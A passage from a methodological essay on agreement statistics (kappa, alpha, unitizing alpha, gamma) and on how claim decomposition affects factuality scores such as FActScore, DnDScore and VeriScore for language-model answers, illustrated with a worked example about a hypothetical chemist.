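Artstein and Poesio defend kappa by arguing that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart. When one category is very common, coders can agree often, and be right often, without making any distinction. Reliability then depends on whether they agree about the rare category. In the skewed example from Di Eugenio and Glass, the coders never agreed that a case belonged to the rare category.

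Artstein and Poesio also show this algebraically. Let δ be the share of units that both coders put in the rare category, and let ε be half the share on which they disagree. If both coders use the categories at the same rates,

κ = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

For A and B, δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, so kappa is about 0.40 − 0.03, or 0.37. The 0.40 is the share of one verifier's rejections that the other also made, 2 out of 5. When rejections are rare, kappa is close to the probability that one verifier will reject a claim the other has rejected.

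This defence is convincing for claim checking, because a pipeline is meant to find unsupported claims. The alternatives do badly here because they give the program that approves everything a higher agreement with A than B gets, even though B rejected two of the same claims as A. For the program that approves everything, 2A_o − 1 is 0.90 and AC1 is about 0.95, compared with 0.88 and 0.93 for B.

A different objection, made by Zhao (2024) in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, is that kappa and alpha assume that coders guess deliberately and as much as possible. A real verifier probably guesses only when the evidence is unclear. If so, the chance agreement of 90.5% is too high, and a kappa of 0.37 understates how reliable A and B are. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested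 this objection in a controlled experiment, and the 2024 paper reports that both coefficients predict true reliability poorly. Krippendorff rejected an earlier version of the criticism, arguing that most of the supposed paradoxes came from a misleading use of words. This dispute is about how much agreement to subtract for chance, and it doesn't change the fact that A and B had only two of their five rejections in common.

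### How high is high enough?

Krippendorff's customary advice is to rely on data if alpha is at least 0.800, to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.800, and to discard the data if it is lower. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* repeats these limits and recommends stricter ones where a mistake could endanger someone's life. The verdicts of A and B would be unusable by this standard.

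In *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that correlations between hand-coded variables tend to be statistically insignificant when reliability is below that level. This has no obvious bearing on whether one language model scores higher than another. According to Di Eugenio and Glass, Krippendorff considered the scale only a plausible standard that had emerged from his and his colleagues' work. Artstein and Poesio note that he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Medical researchers, however, often accept values above 0.4.

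Researchers can choose a less arbitrary limit by working out how much error goes with each level of agreement. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) did this in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests* for a task in which people timed events on video. They added known random and systematic errors to 300 reference measurements to create 4,900 simulated evaluators. Developers of claim pipelines could do something similar by corrupting a set of trusted verdicts and seeing when the scores become misleading.

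Hayes and Krippendorff argue that researchers should ask whether agreement falls too far short of perfect, and how certain the answer is, because beating chance isn't enough. In their example, five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about an election candidate, with some ratings missing, and alpha was 0.76. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled the data repeatedly and estimated a 95% chance that the true value was below 0.80 but only about a 1% chance that it was below 0.70.

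For rare categories the uncertainty can be much larger. If A and B each reject 5 of the 100 claims, kappa depends heavily on how many rejections they share:

| Claims that both reject | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

One more shared rejection adds about 0.21 to the coefficient, and the verifiers would have to agree perfectly to pass 0.8. A sample of 100 claims is too small for such a test. Krippendorff advises sampling enough units for each category to yield at least five agreements by chance. If two verifiers each reject 5% of claims, the probability that both reject a given claim by chance is 0.0025, so the sample would need about 2,000 claims.

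Even a coefficient above 0.8 doesn't guarantee good data, because the kind of error matters as well as the amount. Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels and introduced coding errors. They trained a classifier on 2,000 of the flawed labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items. When the errors were random, the classifier was more accurate than the flawed test labels suggested. When the simulated coder overused one label, the classifier learned to overuse it too, so its test results could look better than they really were. This could happen even with kappa above 0.8 if the relationship to be learned was weak. A verifier that answers "supported" too often makes the same kind of error, and the coefficient alone doesn't distinguish it from random mistakes.

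### What a prompt does not supply

A coefficient is informative only if the researchers collected the data properly. In Krippendorff's scheme, which Artstein and Poesio summarise, the researchers need a codebook that defines every category and explains step by step how to apply it. They must finish the codebook before producing the data, and state how they chose the coders so that others can find similar ones. Three or more coders work from these instructions without consulting each other. The researchers may train them, but must document the training so that someone else could repeat it. Krippendorff warns that undocumented training, coders who know each other well, and settling doubtful cases by discussion all raise agreement without making the data more reproducible.

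A prompt meets some of these requirements better than most projects with human coders do. It is written down, every run receives the same text, and separate sessions can't exchange information unless someone connects them. OpenAI published its two prompts for GPT-5, so other researchers can give the same instructions to a different model.

A prompt is often much less complete than a codebook. For example, a source might give Lindqvist's birth year as "around 1930" when the claim is that she was born in 1931. A good codebook would settle whether the source supports the claim, while a short prompt with a few examples leaves that to the model. Human coders might raise the question in training, and the researchers could then add a rule, but a model may just return a verdict. Developers can find such cases themselves and revise the prompt, but they then need to test agreement on new claims, because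 they fitted the revised prompt to the old ones.

The prompt also doesn't document the coder's training. Outsiders can't inspect most of a language model's extensive training, which affects how it interprets a word like "supported". Two models may therefore agree for reasons that have little to do with the prompt. Giving the same prompt to human coders would help show how much of the agreement comes from the instructions. Repeating the test later may be harder, because a company can change or withdraw a model.

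Running one model in two separate sessions uses the same coder twice, so it measures stability rather than agreement between independent coders, even if the developers call the runs a panel of judges. Two models from one company are separate coders, but they resemble the close acquaintances that Krippendorff advises against using. Hayes and Krippendorff also require the units to be independent. OpenAI's verifier receives claims in batches of ten, so its verdict on the year of Lindqvist's medal could affect its verdict on what she won it for.

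Kappa and alpha, as calculated here, also require the verifiers to judge the same list of claims. If one extractor splits the Lindqvist answer into seven claims and another into five, the verdicts no longer match one to one, and measuring agreement requires a coefficient that allows for units of unequal length.

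## How is agreement measured when coders must choose the units themselves?

Krippendorff describes ordinary alpha as a measure for observers who judge the same predefined units. When coders also decide where each unit begins and ends, it isn't clear which of their units to compare with each other.

AgreeStat's *Analysis of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability Data*, a chapter from a handbook on agreement statistics, gives an example in which two annotators mark the clinical findings in the sentence "The patient has had a mild sore throat without fever symptoms". Both find a sore throat and an absence of fever, but one starts the first finding at "a" and the other at "mild", and they end the second finding at different words. Counting only identical passages would give zero agreement, even though both annotators understood the sentence in the same way.

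Content analysts call choosing the units "unitizing", and in a claim pipeline the extractor does it. Agreement on verdicts doesn't measure whether extractors would choose the same units, because two verifiers could reach a kappa of 1 on a list of claims that no other extractor would have produced.

### Comparing boundaries

In *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, Krippendorff (2014) says Harold Guetzkow was the first to address the reliability of unitizing, in 1950. Guetzkow treated it as a separate problem from categorizing, and his coefficient compares how many units two coders find. Krippendorff objects that coders can find the same number of units without finding the same units. For example, one extractor could list the year and place of Lindqvist's birth while another listed the year of her medal and the reason for it, and they would agree perfectly by this measure.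 The count still matters for claim pipelines because it is the T in factual precision.

Krippendorff published a coefficient for unitizing in 1995 and extended it in *Measuring the Reliability of Qualitative Text Analysis Data* (2004). For two overlapping units, it adds the squared distance between their starts to the squared distance between their ends. In his worked example, one coder marks two passages and the other marks three. The first passages nearly coincide. The second passages have lengths of 30 and 20 but overlap by only 5, and the third has no counterpart. The coefficient for these passages is still 0.73, within the range where Krippendorff would allow tentative conclusions from ordinary alpha. The usual thresholds may need rethinking for this kind of data.

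The formula was complicated enough to put people off using it. Krippendorff offered a simpler one in 2013, but researchers at the University of Caen ran it on artificial data and found that it was insensitive to some disagreements, so he withdrew it. Its replacement, written Uα, measures lengths along the text, here in words. If a unit from one coder overlaps a unit from the other, their difference is

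δ = length of the stretch they cover together − length of their overlap

If a unit falls entirely within a passage that the other coder left unmarked, δ is twice the unit's length. The observed disagreement D_o is the average of δ over all the overlapping pairs and unmatched units. For the expected disagreement D_e, Krippendorff pairs every unit with every other, whoever marked it, and averages the differences over the positions in which the two could meet. If the units have no categories, this simplifies to

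D_e = Σℓ² / Σℓ

where ℓ is the length of a unit and the sums run over both coders' units. The coefficient is then 1 − D_o / D_e, as for ordinary alpha. Categories add a penalty when coders mark the same passage but label it differently.

Suppose that coders A and B mark the facts in the answer about Lindqvist:

| Coder A | Coder B | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "born in 1931" | "born in 1931 in Uppsala" | 5 − 3 = 2 |
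| "in Uppsala" | "born in 1931 in Uppsala" | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| "a Swedish chemist and writer" | "a Swedish chemist and writer" | 0 |
| "won the Halden Medal in 1974" | "won the Halden Medal in 1974" | 0 |
| "for her work on zeolites" | nothing | 2 × 5 = 10 |

The differences add up to 15 over five comparisons, so D_o is 3. A's units have lengths of 3, 2, 5, 6 and 5 words, and B's have lengths of 5, 5 and 6. Their squares add up to 185 and the lengths to 37, so D_e is 5, and

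Uα = 1 − 3 / 5 = 0.40

Most of the disagreement comes from the zeolites. If B had marked them too, D_o would fall to 1, D_e would stay at 5, and Uα would be 0.80. If B had instead separated the year of birth from the place but still ignored the zeolites, Uα would be about 0.57. In both cases B has four units to A's five, so the effect on T is the same. Omitting the zeolites lowers Uα much more than the merger does because it leaves five words unmarked.

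By 2016 Krippendorff and three colleagues from Caen had expanded this into a family of five coefficients. Most of the others add up the lengths of overlapping passages and largely ignore where one unit stops and the next begins. One measures only whether coders marked the same words as relevant. If B marks the zeolites, that coefficient is 1, even though the coders marked different numbers of units. In Krippendorff's example with two coders and nine units, coefficients in the family range from 0.34 to 0.74 on the same data, so a reported "alpha for unitizing" is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which one it used.

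*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that alpha, especially in its unitizing form, is also harder to implement and interpret than simpler measures, and that its confidence intervals are harder to calculate.

### Aligning whole units

Measuring agreement by length gives long units more influence. Mathet, in *The Agreement Measure γcat a Complement to γ*, gives an example in which two annotators agree on how to label "Barack Hussein Obama II" but disagree about a later mention of "Obama". They agree on one of the two labels, or 50%, but weighting by length raises their agreement to 80%, because the first name has four words and the second has one. Factual precision weights every claim equally regardless of length, so an agreement measure for extractors should probably do the same.

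Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced gamma in 2015 to compare whole units. It first calculates a dissimilarity for each pair of units from different annotators, which grows as their boundaries move apart and is larger if their categories differ. It then aligns the units in groups that contain at most one from each annotator, leaving a unit without a partner if nothing suitable is available. The disorder of a group is the average dissimilarity within it, and gamma uses the alignment that gives the lowest disorder overall. Calling this disorder δ, and the disorder in randomly resampled annotations δ_e,

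γ = 1 − δ / δ_e

In the Lindqvist example, B's "born in 1931 in Uppsala" can pair with only one of A's two birth units. The other stays unpaired, so gamma counts the merger as a missing unit, which is close to the merger's effect on T. Gamma also allows one annotator's units to overlap.

According to AgreeStat's chapter, unitizing may not need a correction for chance, because annotators can start and stop anywhere and would hardly ever choose the same boundaries by luck. Only the agreement on categories would need correcting. This argument seems strong for a long document but is weaker for a short sentence with a few natural breaks, such as the one about Lindqvist's birth and profession, where even a careless annotator would probably choose some of the same places as a careful one.

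Many projects skip the correction and report F1, which for two lists of units is

F1 = 2 × matched units / (units in the first list + units in the second)

Measured agreement depends on how similar two units must be to count as a match. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), annotators marked units of argument in contributions to public consultations. Their F1 was 0.72 when the overlap had to cover at least half of each unit, and 0.42 when the units had to be identical.

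### Earlier lists of facts

Researchers who evaluate summaries faced this problem long before claim pipelines existed. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004, annotators read several human summaries of the same articles and look for information that recurs. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes six summaries of an industrial espionage case. All six mention, in very different words, that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, and three give the date. The move and its date each become a "summary content unit", which the annotator labels in their own words. Other annotators then look for these units in machine-written summaries.

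The method therefore involves two kinds of agreement, one on making the units and one on finding them in a summary. For the second, Nenkova and colleagues report alphas between 0.49 and 0.68 across six pairs of annotators, who were untrained and short of time. Each pair worked from a shared list of 88 to 171 units, and agreeing that a unit occurred but not how often counted as partial agreement. The two annotators' scores for the same summary still differed by only about 0.06 on average. Annotators can disagree about many single units and still reach similar scores, because different sets of units can add up to similar totals.

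Creating the units is closer to what an extractor does. Passonneau reported in 2010 that alpha ranged from 0.61 to 0.89 on ten pyramids. The competing systems also ranked in the same order whichever annotator's pyramids were used, although different annotators' units usually didn't align exactly.

Van Halteren and Teufel developed a similar unit, the factoid, and reported agreement of 0.86 and 0.87. Nenkova and colleagues attribute part of the gap between these figures and the Pyramid figures to how the two projects counted decisions. Teufel and van Halteren assumed that an annotator considers every factoid for every sentence, which makes 3,060 decisions for 153 factoids and 20 sentences. The Pyramid calculation would count one decision per factoid, or 153.

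The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST, uses "nuggets", atomic pieces of information that a good answer might contain. In the older evaluations, assessors identified nuggets by reading the systems' answers and the results of their own searches. Nenkova and colleagues thought this left assessors a lot of freedom in identifying nuggets and deciding which were vital.

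*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes a procedure in which a language model drafts 30 nuggets for each question, deliberately too many, and NIST assessors add, remove or combine them. This takes about an hour per question, which suggests that the assessors do more than approve the draft. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) sets out conditions that combine manual, edited and fully automatic nuggets with manual or automatic matching. Comparing scores across these conditions can show whether machine-made lists lead to the same results as human ones, but not whether two assessors would have written the same nuggets. An assessor who starts from a draft is also likely to keep much of the way it divides the information.

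*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), which used atomic content units to evaluate summaries, has a similar gap. It reports an alpha of about 0.75, high for this kind of work, but that figure measures how well crowd workers agreed on whether a given unit appeared in a summary. Liu and colleagues wrote the roughly 21,800 units themselves, from human-written reference summaries. They acknowledge that different people would write somewhat different units, and that a practical definition of an atomic fact may be impossible.

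They argue that this subjectivity shouldn't bias comparisons, because every system's summary is scored against the same units. That is reasonable for summaries with a shared reference, but it doesn't apply to a claim pipeline, where the extractor makes a new list from each model's answer. The extractor may divide the same facts differently if one model writes long compound sentences and another writes short plain ones.

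### From passages to claims

A search found no papers that apply alpha for unitizing or gamma to AI claim extraction. One of the closest studies, *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), measured agreement among human annotators. Three annotators reached an alpha of 0.80 on whether a sentence from a scientific paper contained a claim, although with only 60 sentences the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.92. When they had to break claims into parts, alpha was 0.64 for the subject, 0.65 for the object and 0.46 for the predicate that connects them. Disagreements over subjects and objects came mainly from complex sentences with several claims, the kind of sentence decomposition is supposed to handle.

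The coefficients need some changes before they fit extracted claims, because they compare passages and an extractor writes new sentences. Extracted claims also share words. In the original example, all seven include "Mara Lindqvist". According to Mathet's (2016) manual for Krippendorff's software, the alphas were not designed for overlapping units from one annotator, and the program does not load them. Gamma accepts overlaps, but it treats a unit as one continuous passage, and a claim's words can be scattered. "Mara Lindqvist was a writer" comes from the beginning, middle and end of its sentence, with other facts in between, and "Mara Lindqvist won the Halden Medal in 1974" takes the name from one sentence and the medal from the next.

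One adaptation is to trace each claim back to the words it came from and compare sets of words. *PropSegmEnt* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022) presents a corpus of over 45,000 propositions in roughly this form. Three trained raters divided each sentence from a set of Wikipedia and news articles into propositions, marking each one as a selection of words that could have gaps and overlap with other selections. The instructions were stricter than a typical extraction prompt. Each proposition had to be a distinct fact, include all the relevant words in the sentence, and not simply combine other propositions.

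Chen and colleagues compared two raters' propositions using the Jaccard similarity of the words selected for each, which is the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. Two propositions could match if their similarity was at least 0.8, and each could match only one other. The raters' F1 was 0.57. Kappa on whether another document supported a proposition was 0.84. F1 and kappa aren't on the same scale, but these figures suggest that people find it harder to agree on the list of propositions than on the verdicts. For matched propositions, kappa on which words to include was 0.63, which leaves out cases where the raters divided the sentence too differently to match. About 90% of the sentences that conveyed any information contained more than one proposition, so raters usually had to decide how to divide them.

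The threshold is a weakness of this approach. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (2020) also uses Jaccard similarity, on the grounds that the exact boundaries of a proposition are somewhat subjective. But similar words can express different facts. "Mara Lindqvist was a chemist" and "Mara Lindqvist was a writer" share four of their six distinct words, a similarity of 0.67. The claims that she was born in 1931 and that she was born in 1931 in Uppsala have a similarity of 0.71 when traced to the original sentence. Neither pair matches at a threshold of 0.8. Both match at 0.6, which means that being a chemist and being a writer count as the same fact.

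Tracing claims to the words they came from also hides errors in rewriting. If one extractor writes that Lindqvist won the medal for her work on zeolites, and another writes that she won it for discovering them, the extractors appear to agree perfectly because both claims come from the same words, although the second claim may well be false. The person or model doing the tracing may also make mistakes.

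The other adaptation compares meanings. Two claims count as the same if each entails the other, meaning that a person who accepts either one would conclude that the other is true. Researchers could match two extractors' lists this way and calculate F1. A partial precedent is the two-stage metric in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023), in which one model extracts content units from a reference summary and a second checks whether another summary entails each unit. The metric checks entailment in only one direction, which is enough to tell whether a summary covers a fact but not whether two claims are equivalent.

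Mutual entailment would catch the discovery of zeolites if the model comparing the claims detected the difference. That model can also make errors. It might use general knowledge to infer from Lindqvist's birth in Uppsala that she was Swedish, and so miss that an extractor had dropped her nationality. Repeated facts need a rule too. In *Not Worth Mentioning?* (2026), a pilot study in which annotators marked the important propositions in a document, kappa rose by about 6 points when duplicates counted as interchangeable. For claim lists, ignoring duplicates would hide a difference that matters, because a repeated claim adds to T each time it appears.

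Mutual entailment works worst when extractors produce claims of different sizes. Suppose a second extractor turns the Lindqvist answer into three claims: that she was born in 1931 in Uppsala, that she was a Swedish chemist and writer, and that she won the Halden Medal in 1974 for her work on zeolites. Each of these entails two or three of the original seven, but none of the seven entails any of the three. There are therefore no mutual matches and F1 is 0, although the two lists contain the same information. Under a looser test that checks each claim against the whole of the other list, every claim would pass and agreement would be perfect, even though factual precision is calculated out of seven claims for one list and three for the other.

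## How much does the score depend on how the text is split?

The answer about Lindqvist contains one error, the year of the medal, but its score depends heavily on how the extractor splits it. The simplest split treats each sentence as one claim:

1. Mara Lindqvist, born in 1931 in Uppsala, was a Swedish chemist and writer.
2. Mara Lindqvist won the Halden Medal in 1974 for her work on zeolites.

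The wrong year makes the whole second claim unsupported, so factual precision is 1/2, or 50%. The split used so far gives seven claims: her year of birth, her place of birth, her nationality, her two professions, the year of the medal and the reason for it. Only the year of the medal fails, and precision is 6/7, or 86%. A very thorough extractor might add four more claims that follow from the answer:

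- Mara Lindqvist was born.
- Mara Lindqvist won a medal.
- Mara Lindqvist won the Halden Medal.
- Mara Lindqvist worked on zeolites.

All four are true, so precision rises to 10/11, or 91%. F1@10 changes even more, because its recall term counts supported claims:

| Split | Supported claims | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Separate facts | 6 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
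| With trivial claims | 10 of 11 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Researchers can offset some of the change in F1@K by basing K on the same extractor's typical number of claims, as Song and colleagues do, but precision has no such adjustment.

Finer splitting tends to raise precision because a supported claim yields only supported pieces, while an unsupported claim often contains some true ones. Suppose a list has s supported and u unsupported claims. A finer extractor turns each supported claim into a supported pieces, and each unsupported claim into c supported and d unsupported pieces. The ratio of supported to unsupported claims changes from s/u to (as + cu)/(du), so precision rises if

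a + c × u/s > d

When the two sentences are split into seven claims, a is 5 and the other quantities are all 1, which gives 6 > 1. Precision falls only if the extractor repeats the error often enough. Precision would be 1/4 if the extractor left the first sentence whole but turned the second into three claims: Lindqvist won a medal in 1974, she won the Halden Medal in 1974, and she won it in 1974 for her work on zeolites.

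### One set of biographies, six ways to split it

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how the splitting method affects the score on real answers. They used biographies released by Min and colleagues, 500 from each of 12 language models. They split each biography with six different methods, using the same evidence and verifier each time.

Three of the methods used existing prompts from FActScore, a dataset called WiCE, and Chen and colleagues, who also built PropSegmEnt. A fourth prompt supplied a grammatical analysis of each sentence. The fifth method, PredPatt, is a program that extracts statements from the grammatical analysis. A language model then turns these statements into full sentences.

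Wanner and colleagues wrote the sixth prompt themselves, drawing on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and a related theory of how sentences describe events. Each claim should state one property of a thing or event, or one relation between two of them. Under this rule, the sentence about the medal splits into the claims that there was a win, that Lindqvist was the winner, that the medal was what she won, and that the win happened in 1974. The theory therefore naturally leads to trivial claims like "Mara Lindqvist was born". They even remark that no method extracted "Alfred Hitchcock passed away" from a sentence that gave the date and place of his death.

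They also introduced DecompScore, the average number of claims per text that are supported by the sentence they came from. The verifier works as in FActScore, but checks each claim against its original sentence instead of Wikipedia. Lindqvist's wrong medal year would pass this test because the answer states it. The last column of the table gives the FActScore after removing claims that fail the test.

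| Method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | FActScore (%) | FActScore after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| Chen prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9 | 37.9 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| Russell-style prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 35.6 |

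Wanner and colleagues conclude that FActScore is sensitive to the splitting method, but the largest gap comes from PredPatt, which garbled many claims. It turned a mention of civil rights into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Among the five prompts, the average score varied by only 2.3 points, even though one prompt produced more than twice as many claims as another. Averages over thousands of biographies seem to vary much less than the Lindqvist example suggests.

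The choice of prompt affects some models' scores more than others'. After filtering, GPT-4's biographies scored 62.6% with the Chen prompt and 57.0% with the Russell-style prompt, while biographies by StableLM, a much weaker model, scored 15.6% and 16.0%. Researchers therefore can't convert one prompt's scores into another's by adding a constant.

Filtering raised every average by about 3 or 4 points, and the removed claims probably explain only part of the increase. With FActScore's prompt, ChatGPT's score rose from 52.2% to 59.9%, although the filter removed only about 2% of its claims. The likely reason is that the data included refusals, such as "I don't have any information on this person", which the extractors turned into claims that then failed. Once the filter removed those claims, the refusals had nothing left to score and would have dropped out of the average. Min and colleagues,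 who leave refusals out, had reported a similar score of 60.4% for the same set. If this explanation is right, ChatGPT's score depended more on how refusals were handled than on which of the five prompts was used.

The worked examples in a prompt seem to influence the claims more than the instruction does. The FActScore and Chen prompts had different instructions but the same examples, and they produced identical lists of claims for the sentence about Nash. Cutting the fixed examples in FActScore's prompt from seven to one added only 1.3 claims per biography and barely changed the score.

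DecompScore is useful for finding garbled claims. PredPatt, for example, produced 33.2 claims per biography, of which the text supported only 29.2. But the score isn't a guide to when an extractor should stop splitting. The three Lindqvist lists would score 2, 7 and 11, and the longest could score even higher by repeating that she was a chemist. Wanner and colleagues acknowledge that the best value for a given text is hard to determine, and they also compare the methods by reading sample lists.

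### Adding context to the same claims

After filtering, the Russell-style prompt had the lowest average score of the five prompts, even though it produced the most claims and, by the algebra above, should have scored high. This was probably because the smallest claims had lost words the verifier needed. Wanner and colleagues restored some of that context in their later paper on DnDScore.

They used the same biographies and the Russell-style prompt, then had a model rewrite each claim so that it made sense on its own. The average FActScore rose from 33.0% to 46.0% with no change in the number of claims. A second version used a single prompt to write each claim in both a short and a rewritten form. Its 36 claims per biography scored 35.9% in the short form and 47.7% in the rewritten form.

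Rewriting the claims changed about 19% of the verdicts, mostly from fail to pass. In almost half of those cases, the rewriting had replaced a pronoun. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" failed, but it passed when "She" was replaced with "Susan Sarandon".

Added context can also expose errors or introduce them. The claim that "the sitcom" featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor passed until the rewriting named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*, in which he was not the lead. A true claim that the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career failed after the rewriting gave him another wrestler's legal name. If an extractor added "winner of the 1974 Halden Medal" to the claim that Mara Lindqvist was a chemist and to the claim that she was a writer, the answer's precision would fall from 6/7 to 4/7.

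DnDScore gives the verifier both forms of a claim and asks it to judge only the short one. The averages ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how Wanner and colleagues produced the claims and the context. With the plain FActScore runs included, the same texts scored from 33.0% to 61.5%. Wanner and colleagues consider DnDScore more robust and give examples where it reaches the right verdict, but they don't compare the averages with human verdicts. The highest average may not be the most accurate, because it came from adding context to each sentence before splitting it, which can repeat the same background in many claims and inflate the score.

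A filter that removes redundant claims shrank the Russell-style lists from 43.5 claims per biography to 24.0, but their FActScore fell only from 33.0% to 32.3%, probably because redundancy was about as common among unsupported claims as among supported ones. When context had been added before splitting, FActScore fell more, from 44.6% to 40.9%. F1@K would fall more sharply in both cases, because losing roughly half the supported claims would also cut recall by about half for answers below the target of K supported claims, unless researchers lowered K.

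### When splitting makes verification worse

Pipelines split answers partly because short claims should be easier to check. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested whether splitting helps a verifier decide if a whole text is supported. They compared checking a text whole with checking it after splitting it by the FActScore, VeriScore or WiCE method. They scored each claim from 0 to 1 and counted the text as supported if the harmonic mean of its claims' scores was above 0.5.

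The table shows results for two of the four datasets, one of claims from Wikipedia and one of ChatGPT answers to questions about world knowledge. AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to compare a claim with evidence. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, so guessing would score 50%.

| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
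|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting mostly helped when the verifier did badly on the whole text. When the verifier was already good, the finest split, FActScore's method, hurt performance most. It lowered MiniCheck's performance by almost 9 points on the Wikipedia claims and GPT-4o-mini's by more than 7 on the ChatGPT answers. Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Smaller claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim is another chance for a distorted claim or a failed search. Easier claims help a good verifier only a little, while the extra errors still lower its performance.

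The score also depends on how the pipeline combines the claim scores. Suppose a verifier gives Lindqvist's true claims 0.95 each and the claim with the wrong year 0.1. The harmonic mean is 0.43 for the seven-claim list, so the pipeline correctly marks the answer unsupported. For the eleven-claim list it is 0.54, and the answer passes. An entirely true answer would also fail if a bad search left one of the seven claims with 0.1. Factual precision is less sensitive to a single error, since one wrong verdict changes a seven-claim score by only one seventh.

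Hu and colleagues then looked at texts that a verifier had judged correctly in one piece but wrongly after splitting. They found four kinds of error in the lists:

- **Omitted context.** The extractor drops an important detail or a logical link, such as the reason for Lindqvist's medal.
- **Ambiguity.** A claim has an unclear subject, as in "She won the medal".
- **Over-decomposition.** The list contains repeated or needlessly small claims, such as "Mara Lindqvist was born".
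- **Altered meaning.** The extractor adds or changes something, for example by writing that Lindqvist won the medal for her novels.

GPT-4o labeled the errors in a larger sample. FActScore's method produced many more over-decomposition errors, while VeriScore's tended to omit context. This fits the methods' designs, since FActScore aims for the smallest possible facts and VeriScore for verifiable ones. Splitting texts that were already short made ambiguity and altered meaning more common.

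Much of the drop in GPT-4o-mini's accuracy seems to have come from these errors rather than from splitting itself. When Hu and colleagues had a model find and correct the errors in FActScore's claim lists, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. On a dataset of political claims, the same correction raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

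### Sentences as units

Sentences can work as well as smaller claims for part of the process. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which models answer questions about videos and cite the moments that support each statement. Before checking the citations, the pipeline removes material that nobody could verify by watching or listening, such as reasoning steps.

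Wan and colleagues tested this filter on sentences and on single claims, with 15 combinations of model and prompt. The best combination had a balanced accuracy of 84.2% on sentences and 80.8% on claims. Sentences did better in 14 of the 15 combinations, twice by at least 11 points. Wan and colleagues nonetheless call the results "highly comparable" and chose sentences because they require less processing.

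The pipeline still splits the remaining sentences into claims before it checks the citations. Its final scores correlated at 0.86 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.58 when a model rated each sentence directly. This favours splitting, but the comparison is uneven because the two methods used different prompts and models, and the human scores also came from claim-by-claim labels.

The score also depended on how much text the extractor processed at once. When GPT-5.2 worked sentence by sentence, its claims matched a human-edited list with an F1 of 81.2, but when it split the whole response at once, F1 fell to 73.3. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 fell only from 81.8 to 80.1. Gemini 3 Pro had written the first draft of the human-edited list, which may have helped it in this comparison.

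### Random variation and systematic differences

An extractor can split the same answer differently on separate runs. This random variation raises some scores and lowers others, so its effect shrinks as researchers average over more answers. Averaging doesn't remove systematic differences, which arise when one extractor regularly splits more finely than another or drops a certain kind of claim.

When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two claim lists were identical for fewer than half of them. The extraction may be more consistent than this result suggests, because most of the models they tested gave answers with 25 or more claims. If each of 25 claims had an independent 97% chance of reappearing unchanged, the whole list would be identical only 47% of the time. A changed list can also leave the score the same, for example if the extractor only reworded a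 true claim.

Evaluating one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts gave F1@100 scores that differed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 5.0. This difference may also reflect changes in search results and verdicts, not only in splitting. It is large compared with the 2.7-point improvement measured for a model trained to be more factual. If the interval compares the runs prompt by prompt, two scores for the same prompt typically differ by about 14 points. The 95% margin for the average difference is then about ±3.5 points with 64 prompts, and would be about ±1.3 points with 500.

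Some of VeriScore's other faults look systematic. From a list of singles by Mindy Smith, it extracted bare song titles as claims and marked them supported. It also counted "a community leader" and "an community leader" as two supported claims about the same woman. Two of the researchers checked 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged 24 of them (8%) not to be claims. The sample was chosen to balance supported and unsupported claims, so 8% is not an estimate of the overall rate of non-claims.

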